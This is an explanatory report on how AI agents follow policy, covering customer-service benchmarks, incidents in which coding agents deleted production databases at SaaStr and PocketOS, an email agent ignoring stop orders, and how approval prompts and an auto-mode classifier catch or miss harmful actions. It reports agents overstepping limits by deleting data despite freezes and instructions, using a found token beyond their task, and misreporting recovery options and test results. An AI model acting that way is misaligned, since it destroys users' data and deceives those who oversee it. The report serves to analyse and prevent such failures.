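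Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs in all. They reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but they did so while following every required step in only 14%. Four out of five runs with the right outcome therefore involved a violation.

The 14% reflects a strict standard, under which failing a single item, however minor, failed the whole run. Fixed rules checked the order of events, and a model judge assessed what the agent had said. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, and Yu and colleagues, one of whom works at the customer-service software company Genesys, say that a failure on their benchmark does not establish that a company broke the law. Still, Kang and colleagues found something similar with a separate checklist for telecoms tasks. Their unguided agent followed every required step in only about 35% of the runs in which it fixed the problem.

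Departing from the required steps sometimes doesn't matter if the customer still gets what she was owed, for instance when the agent looks up her order before greeting her. But many steps exist for the cases in which the result would otherwise be wrong. An agent that never checks identity does no harm, and its records look perfect, until a caller lies about who they are. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan agent that skips the risk assessment and goes straight to approval. A sound borrower would get the same loan either way, so the lender doesn't find out about the missing step until an unsound borrower applies.

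JourneyBench is a benchmark by Balaji and colleagues at Observe.AI, which sells agents for call centres. It gives a conversation zero if the agent omits a required tool call, makes an extra one or makes calls out of order. This catches a skipped risk assessment, but it doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so a false promise like Sam's would pass.

### When the policy has no single answer

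A benchmark can also err in the opposite direction, by failing an agent for a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) of Amadeus, which makes software for airlines, examined the policies behind the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench.

One airline rule lets the agent compensate a customer for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. The rule is unclear about whether the customer must change or cancel to qualify. The models mostly treated this as a requirement and withheld the voucher, but the answer key did not require it. On one such task, three models failed all 12 of their combined attempts. The policy is also unclear about whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights, which is the gap behind the basic economy workaround that Anthropic encountered with Claude Opus 4.5.

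Cao found that such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Agents succeeded in 37% of attempts on those seven and 51% on the rest. Part of this difference comes from his method, since he confirmed a gap only on tasks that at least one run had failed. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5, the best of the three on clear tasks, succeeded in 65% of attempts on those but 32% on the seven with gaps, while Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each did about five points worse on the seven. GPT-5 tended to look for workarounds, and the answer in the key often happened to be a refusal. The figures are rough because each model made only 28 attempts at the seven tasks.

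The retail policy also had two gaps, but neither affected the results. For example, it did not say clearly whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it. Modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject further changes, so no agent had to interpret the rule. The airline's tools did not check eligibility for a cancellation or compensation, so the model had to decide. Cao suggests that a gap causes trouble only when the tools don't settle the question. He also notes that the airline's policy was both more complicated and less protected by its tools, so comparing two domains cannot show which factor mattered more.

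τ³-bench has since revised all seven tasks, changing the customers' instructions and the expected answers but not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrades now have opposite correct answers. One sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones that raised the same question.

The new version has weaknesses besides ambiguous tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used two model judges to rate its airline tasks. They scored the fit between each task and its expected behaviour at 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10, partly because many tasks specify only the final outcome, which leaves little to compare. The judges also estimated that only 31% to 46% of the policy's rules had at least three tasks in which the customer wanted something the rule forbids, so an agent could do well on the benchmark even though most of the policy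 was only lightly tested.

A startup can use Cao's method on a customer's policy before it builds anything. He asks whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, and combines cleanly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated. The homeware shop's policy fails at least two of these tests. "Within 30 days" has no starting point, and the rules on exchanges and refunds together let a customer get cash for a final-sale lamp. A human employee would ask a manager about either case, but an agent usually picks an interpretation without asking and may pick a different one for the next customer.

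### Putting the policy into a script

A model can interpret the same policy differently from one conversation to the next, so vendors increasingly let companies turn some of it into explicit rules. Decagon's business customers write procedures in ordinary language, which its software compiles into structured logic. Support teams using Intercom's agent, Fin, write instructions as they would for a new colleague, then add if/else rules wherever Fin has to be exact. In late 2025, Salesforce introduced a scripting language for its Agentforce agents that lets a business fix certain steps in code and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

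A script for refund requests might require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, and check the date and the final-sale list before offering a refund. The model still interprets the customer's message and words the reply, but it no longer decides whether to check the date.

Balaji and colleagues compared the two approaches. One agent received the whole procedure in a single prompt. The other received one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and ordinary code chose the next step from the result. GPT-4o scored 0.56 for following procedure with the single prompt and 0.72 with the step-by-step method. The cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 with the step-by-step method, higher than the larger GPT-4o with the single prompt.

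Nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement from scripting came in conversations where something went wrong. When the customer supplied every detail and the tools worked, the single-prompt and scripted agents both scored 0.87. When a tool failed, the single-prompt agent scored 0.51 and the scripted agent 0.86. The single-prompt agent often continued without the missing result, while the script made the agent stop. Both agents had more trouble when the customer withheld information, and the scripted agent scored only 0.53. These models are now old, and a stronger one might stop without being told. Observe.AI says its scripted agents handle more than 6,000 calls a day.

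Kang and colleagues tried a looser kind of script with newer models. Their system, PolicyGuide, works like this:

1. Before any customer arrives, a model converts the written policy into a flowchart. Software checks it for missing branches and unreachable steps, and the researchers compare it with the policy.
2. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation and finds the first step in the flowchart that is still incomplete. It accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, though it takes the customer's word for her own choices.
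3. The harness gives the agent a note naming that step, and the agent writes its own reply.
4. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the harness blocks the call and asks the second model for new guidance.

With GPT-5.4, this raised pass^4 from 46% to 62% on the airline tasks and from 19% to 61% on telecoms. In retail it rose from 60% to 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gain on telecoms is consistent with its policy, where about 54% of the requirements have to be met in a particular order, such as diagnosing a fault before trying a repair. In the airline and retail policies, under 5% do. The homeware shop's refund policy is more like the retail one, so it would probably gain little. Extended reasoning may achieve much of the same improvement on telecoms, so the gain there could shrink with a better-configured agent.

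Kang and colleagues also tested a simpler safeguard that steps in only when the agent tries to change a record. On telecoms it barely helped, with a pass^4 of 20%. They explain this with a short proof that even a perfect checker can guarantee a correct procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it. For example, an agent that tells a customer to reset her phone before diagnosing the fault has already broken procedure without trying to change a record. PolicyGuide does not meet this condition either. After it blocks one call, it stops blocking until the customer writes again, so an agent that repeats the call will get through.

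Giving the flowchart to the agent itself lowered pass^4 from 58% to 35% on a subset of the retail tasks, whereas guidance from the second model raised it to 73%. The benefit therefore seems to come from having something outside the agent track its progress through the procedure. The guidance also helped the agent resist persuasive customers who made false claims about their eligibility. On a set of 20 airline tasks, these customers succeeded in 20% of attempts against the ordinary agent and 9% against the guided one. The extra model calls cost about $0.40 per conversation.

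### Requests that fit no script

Companies automated customer service with scripts long before language models, mostly through telephone menus. The menus always followed procedure, but they infuriated callers because anyone whose problem was not listed had nowhere to go. Sierra uses this history to argue against flow-based agents, which it says still run on "if this, then that" even when customers can speak naturally. Sierra has an interest in the argument because it sells an agent that works from goals and guardrails, but it is right that scripts fail customers whose problems they don't cover.

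Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle wants a new lid, not a refund. Decagon's agent uses entry conditions to decide when to select a procedure, Cohen explains in *Building your AOPs*. The refund procedure might match because she mentions damage, and the agent would then lead her through a return she never wanted. If nothing matches, the agent can pass her to a person or improvise from the shop's articles, which brings back the risk that the procedures were meant to remove.

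JourneyBench could not have revealed this problem, because its simulated customers follow the same flowcharts as the scripted agent and so never make a request that doesn't fit them. The tasks in τ²-bench are independent of PolicyGuide's flowcharts, and they did reveal it. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failures. In 10 of them, the second model handed the customer to a person too early, and in the other eight, the agent failed to make a hand-off that the policy required.

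Some vendors try to make their scripts more flexible. Fin can skip steps or return to earlier ones when a customer changes the subject. This improves the conversation but leaves the choice of steps to the model again, so a company that needs an identity check every time has to make that step impossible to skip. Companies could reasonably script the steps where an error costs money or breaks a law and leave the rest open. Sierra does a version of this when it hides account tools until the customer has logged in.

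A scripted agent also repeats any mistake in its script. If the shop's flowchart counts the 30 days from purchase when the owner meant delivery, the agent will refuse every customer whose request falls between the two deadlines, and its pass^k on those requests will be zero. This kind of error is easy to spot and takes one edit to fix, but a gap in the script is harder to notice. The user who wrote to Sam had a problem that Anysphere was still investigating, so no script could have contained the right explanation. At most, a script could have sent any login fault it did not cover to an engineer.

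## Coding agents that deleted production databases

A coding agent can do more damage than a support bot like Sam because it runs commands on the systems where a business keeps its records. Software companies usually separate production, the version of a product that customers use, from a development or staging version where they test changes. In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted production data that nobody had asked it to touch.

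### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Nine days into the work, the agent got an empty result from a database query and ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

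The agent could reach those records because the test and live versions of the app shared its only database. Lemkin's team had not realised this.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described rollback as covering database changes. Neon, which hosted the databases for Replit, typically kept up to seven days of history for this purpose.

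SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that information, the agent could easily have made a confident guess. Missing documentation is a weaker explanation for Lemkin's other complaints, reported by NDTV, that the agent invented data and reports and misreported software test results.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed these changes but objected that users still could not enforce a freeze, because planning mode does not lock the project.

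### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging. The sequence below comes from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
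2. Without asking, it set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over everything in his Railway account.
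5. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and carried it out immediately.
6. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the remaining data.

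Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that PocketOS has all its data again. Railway's explanation, he reports, is that it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard.

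Some sources still report the data as lost, even though it was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a tracker of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a month after the recovery, that PocketOS had lost some data permanently. Crane's own statement that Railway recovered the data is better evidence, since he had no obvious reason to play down the loss.

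### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, but none of them stopped this command. He considers Railway's failures worse, because a single request could delete a live database and its backups, and because every token, in his view, allowed any operation.

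Railway disputes the last point. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that Crane could have chosen, including one limited to a single project and environment, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Cooper described the cause to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. He also acknowledged that the request went to an old part of Railway's system that lacked a safeguard. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but could not undo one requested by a program. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to requests from programs.

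Crane and Railway may both be right about the tokens. Abdelwahab describes stored tokens that differ in which projects they cover, and he mentions no option to allow domain changes but forbid deletions. If Crane had chosen a token for production alone to manage its domains, that token would presumably still have allowed the production database to be deleted.

Cursor's side is largely missing. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either. In Cursor's defence, the agent deleted the database with an ordinary web request. A filter for familiar ways of deleting files would have missed it, and it would be hard to recognise as dangerous without knowing Railway's commands.

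Other critics blame Crane's setup. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user comments that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Others in the thread call the tokens dangerous and ask for narrower ones. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* includes a reply to those who blame the customer, comparing PocketOS to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist.

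The critics' point about backups is reasonable, because Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere. Their criticism about the token is less persuasive, because Crane did not know how much the token could do and Railway had not warned him. Crane has contacted lawyers, but who should pay for such losses is a separate question.

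### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as a written admission, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

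A model answers such a question as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the prompt. Here the prompt would have included the rules, the record of the deletion and a question from a user who had just lost his database. Another model with no part in the deletion, given the same material, could have written much the same confession. The confession would look the same whether the agent had assumed that the volume belonged to staging or had never considered where it belonged.

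The rule the agent quoted also fits the event poorly. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the agent stretched the rule after the fact to cover what it had done. It quoted another line, apparently from PocketOS's own instructions, that ordered it in profane terms never to guess. That order does apply, but a model can obey it only if it can tell when it is guessing.

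Replit's agent also confessed, according to Tom's Hardware. It wrote that it had "panicked", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the disaster, it answered 95 out of 100. The same agent had wrongly told him that his data could not be recovered. Its account of its own motives deserves no more trust than that claim, which Lemkin could at least check.

The text the model wrote before the deletion would be stronger evidence than its confession, especially any reasoning about which environment the volume belonged to. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but none of that reasoning. The confession also cannot show whether the rule had any effect. To test that, an engineer could recreate the situation in a test environment, run it several hundred times with and without the rule, and count the deletions.

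### Instructions and permissions

Lemkin's warnings and Crane's rules were both instructions, and an instruction only makes an action less likely. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a year, and the agent would delete something important without being asked in one session in 1,000, or about 50 times a year. If a firmly worded rule makes these deletions 100 times less likely, the company still has a 39% chance of at least one during the year. A hosting company whose customers run a million sessions a day with the same rule would see about ten deletions daily.

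Repeating the rule may not help much, because the same model reads all eleven warnings in the same prompt and can disregard them together.

An agent cannot delete a database without the necessary permission, even if the model requests the deletion. But an agent's permissions are easy to misjudge, because in practice they include those of every password and token it can find. PocketOS never gave its agent the right to delete a production database, but one of the files the agent could access contained a token with that right.

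The software that enforces a limit can also fail. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from making changes before approval. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user in this mode told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced the mode. Engineers can find such a bug and fix it for every user, but nobody can fix a model's tendency to ignore an instruction as precisely.

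### Where the chain could have broken

Engineers had standard protections against accidental deletion long before there were agents. The table shows how five of them bear on the two incidents.

| Protection | SaaStr, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A database login without the right to delete would have blocked the commands | A token for domains alone could not have deleted the volume | The agent stops whenever a task needs more access |
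| Separate environments | The agent would have damaged only test data | PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production | The agent cannot repair live data directly |
| Sandbox | Little help if the live database was inside it | It could have hidden the token or blocked the request to Railway | The agent loses access to files and services it may need |
| Delayed deletion | Little help, because the agent deleted records inside a database | Crane could have undone the deletion within 48 hours | Deleted data takes up storage for longer |
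| Independent backups | Neon's history of changes served this purpose | Railway's off-site copies served this purpose | Storage, and the time it takes to restore |

Least privilege would have stopped both incidents at the earliest point, but it requires someone to predict what access each task needs. Coding agents do varied tasks, so developers are tempted to grant broad access once to avoid interruptions. Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more access than the user it works for. That rule would not have protected PocketOS, because Crane was entitled to delete his own database and the agent needed less access than he had.

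Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated service that issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's computer and offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The service also doesn't help if an old token is still in a file, because an agent that can run commands can use it to bypass the service, as this one did.

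Replit has gone furthest in separating environments. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. This addresses Lemkin's problem much better than another warning to the agent would have. However, users have to correct errors in live records by hand or find another way to do it.

Even on Replit, the agent can still affect production data. When a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the development database's structure carry over to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, the publishing software deletes the column's data. Replit flags risky changes, lets users try them on a copy and asks for approval before applying them. Some apps use another company's database and store the login details in the project. Replit's restriction presumably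 doesn't cover those databases, and its agent can check the stored login details.

A strict sandbox would have stopped the agent's request in the PocketOS case, because the agent sent it from the command line, where a sandbox can block internet access. But coding agents use the internet to install software and read documentation. A company can allow only approved sites, but if it wants its agent to put new versions online, it has to approve the hosting company, which is where the damage occurred in this case.

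Delayed deletion interferes least with an agent's work, since the agent can still delete things and a person can reverse a mistake. But it also affects other programs. Abdelwahab notes that automated scripts had long relied on Railway carrying out requests at once, and a script that deletes a volume to free up space now has to wait. The delay also may not cover every kind of deletion. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but restoring individual rows involves a separate recovery process.

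Someone also has to notice the loss in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent changed prices or dates, the errors could go undetected for weeks, and by then the recent backups would contain them too.

Independent backups rescued both companies, although they do not prevent deletions. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases, and Railway kept disaster backups whether or not customers had set up their own. The agent's credentials must not be able to delete the backups, and the people affected need to know that the backups exist. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because he believed the agent, and PocketOS's customers spent a weekend reconstructing bookings that Railway already had.

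Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A person who saw the words "delete volume" would probably have refused, but people who approve many requests a day tend to pay less attention to each one.

### Later cases, and attempts to count them

Such accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. This time the backups saved only part of the data. Antipov draws the same lesson about the danger of giving an agent unlimited rights.

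In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to another location on the computer. A program that follows a junction while deleting can erase files far outside the folder it was cleaning up. A better-worded rule about asking permission might not help here, because the agent could mistake the deletion for one limited to files the user wanted gone.

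Large companies have had similar trouble. Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment while troubleshooting in 2025. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in a service customers use to analyse their cloud costs.

Halamish and Tokarev, who work at the data security vendor Cyera, have also made the most ambitious attempt to count such events. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, of which 188 involved harm to an organisation with no outside attacker. They classify 65 incidents as deletions of data or code, mostly by coding agents.

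The total of 188 incidents is not fully reliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some of their examples are also weak. One is an exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services, which they trace to a publicly accessible database rather than to an agent's actions. Several others are complaints that individual users posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The error about PocketOS also suggests that the review missed some later corrections.

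Cyera benefits if the problem looks large. Two months after the count appeared, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) opened with the Replit deletion. It belongs to a series promoting a new product, Agent Guardian. Cyera's interest doesn't make the incidents false, and Halamish and Tokarev are probably right that companies keep many others private.

They found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose steeply from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. If so, the count is weak evidence of whether each agent has become more or less dangerous. If the number of sessions grew tenfold while deletions grew fivefold, the risk per session would have halved. Publicity could also have raised the count, since people are more likely to report their own accidents after a story like Crane's.

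A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. A company with one incident in a million sessions counts the same in these figures as a company with one in ten.

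Measuring the risk properly would require counting the sessions in which an agent could have destroyed something important, as well as those in which it did. Cursor, Replit and Railway could each estimate part of this from their own logs.

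## Asking a person to approve each action

Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Two months before Crane lost his database, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had relied only on telling her agent to wait for approval. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy her email. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

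The agent had handled a small practice inbox well for weeks and gained Yue's trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox, it started deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked it from her phone what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its "keep list". She ran to the computer and killed the processes. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026).

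Yue says, in an explanation Willison also quotes, that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. Compaction is the shortening that Bolin describes in Codex. If a model can process 200,000 tokens at once and each email takes up 500, about 400 emails fill the space. A summary then replaces the conversation. It might record that the user wants old email cleared out and which messages to keep, but omit that she wants to approve each deletion, so the model would no longer have that instruction in its prompt.

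The practice inbox could not have revealed this problem because it was too small to trigger compaction.

The explanation relies on Yue's own account, and it doesn't cover why the agent didn't obey three later orders to stop. OpenClaw may have delivered them too late, or the model may have disregarded them. But other users have had similar trouble. In Wu's *Making OpenClaw remember what it's doing after compaction*, a user running the agent across a dozen chat channels reports that it often lost track of restrictions as conversations grew long.

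A harness can store standing instructions separately and add them back after each compaction. That would help, but the model could still fail to follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses Yue's case to distinguish an instruction from an enforced boundary. If the harness had held every delete command until Yue pressed a button, her protection would not have depended on whether her instruction was still in the model's context.

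### Prompts and ways around them

In the manual mode of Claude Code, a coding product, the agent can read and search files freely, but the harness requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can add a command to an allow-list so that it runs without an approval prompt, or switch to a mode that skips all such prompts. Step limits, by contrast, return control to the user however harmless the next step is. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents reported limits of ten steps or fewer.

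An allow-list can easily be too broad. Unlike a rule that permits only a code formatter, a rule that permits any Python program allows almost anything, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or told the product not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

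Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This does not prove that they are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that many commands were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they examine plans more closely, though a user can also reject a plan because she prefers another approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

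The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's records were at risk. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with its own classifier. Even so, developers would have to be several times more attentive than these testers for the prompts to offer much protection.

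Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, so developers are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

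### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request does not show what the file contains.

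One study tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. The last version presented the same facts as the log but explained how they were connected, for example by stating that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows. This lowered approvals to 24%.

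The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence for giving reviewers more information than for arranging it in any particular way. The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the connected version, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. They made only 12 decisions, too few to cause much real fatigue, and a reviewer who rarely sees an unsafe request would probably catch a smaller share of them.

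### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a model reviews most of the actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. It became the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier that year, explains the process:

1. The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. It keeps the user's narrow allow-rules but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
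2. For other actions, a classifier gives a quick yes or no on whether to block, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

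The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent cannot argue that a deletion is safe. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them. The classifier is also meant to block an agent that hits a login error and searches for other credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

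In tests on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The quick check alone missed 6.6% of those 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangers to get far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. Like the agent, the classifier has to infer what someone would endorse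 from a few words, which is difficult for both.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The tired testers caught only six that it missed, so if both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught just under 90%.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

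Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Checking before and after the work

Approval prompts are only one part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. They found four forms of oversight:

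- **Control in advance:** developers set permissions and write standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- **Joint planning:** they agree on an approach with the agent and divide the work into small pieces.
- **Monitoring:** they watch the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** they read the code, run tests and correct mistakes.

The developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly, and talked most about reviewing the results. Salerno and colleagues later found a similar preference, with 52.3% of respondents checking the result after the agent had finished and 30.8% reviewing changes step by step. Still, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary.

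Reviewing afterwards works reasonably well for code, because developers can restore an earlier version, but it is much less useful when an agent has sent a confidential file. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers took shortcuts. They accepted the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature and thought it "looked legit" before shipping it in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

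### Asking less often

Suppose a developer receives 200 prompts a day, and one of them, equally likely to come at any point, is for a harmful action. She catches it 17% of the time if it is among the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time if it comes later. These rates come from Anthropic's testers. Her average chance of catching it is:

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Suppose the harness requests approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, about ten a day. It correctly classifies 90% of harmful actions as hard to reverse and lets the other 10% through. Even with only ten prompts, the developer still catches 17% of the harmful actions she is shown, so she stops about 15% of all harmful actions. The last row of the table assumes that the ten prompts also show the relevant history and that she does as well as the volunteers who saw the connected version.

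| What the harness asks about | Prompts a day | Harmful actions stopped | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 8% | 54 minutes |
| Irreversible actions | 10 | 15% | 3 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, with history | 10 | 68% | 6 minutes |

At the 17% catch rate, asking selectively is better if the harness flags at least 47% of harmful actions. But asking less often only prevents fatigue, and the testers missed most dangerous commands even before they got tired. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from better information, and the 68% figure is optimistic because half the requests those volunteers saw were unsafe. Reviewing all 200 actions with that much information would take nearly two hours a day.

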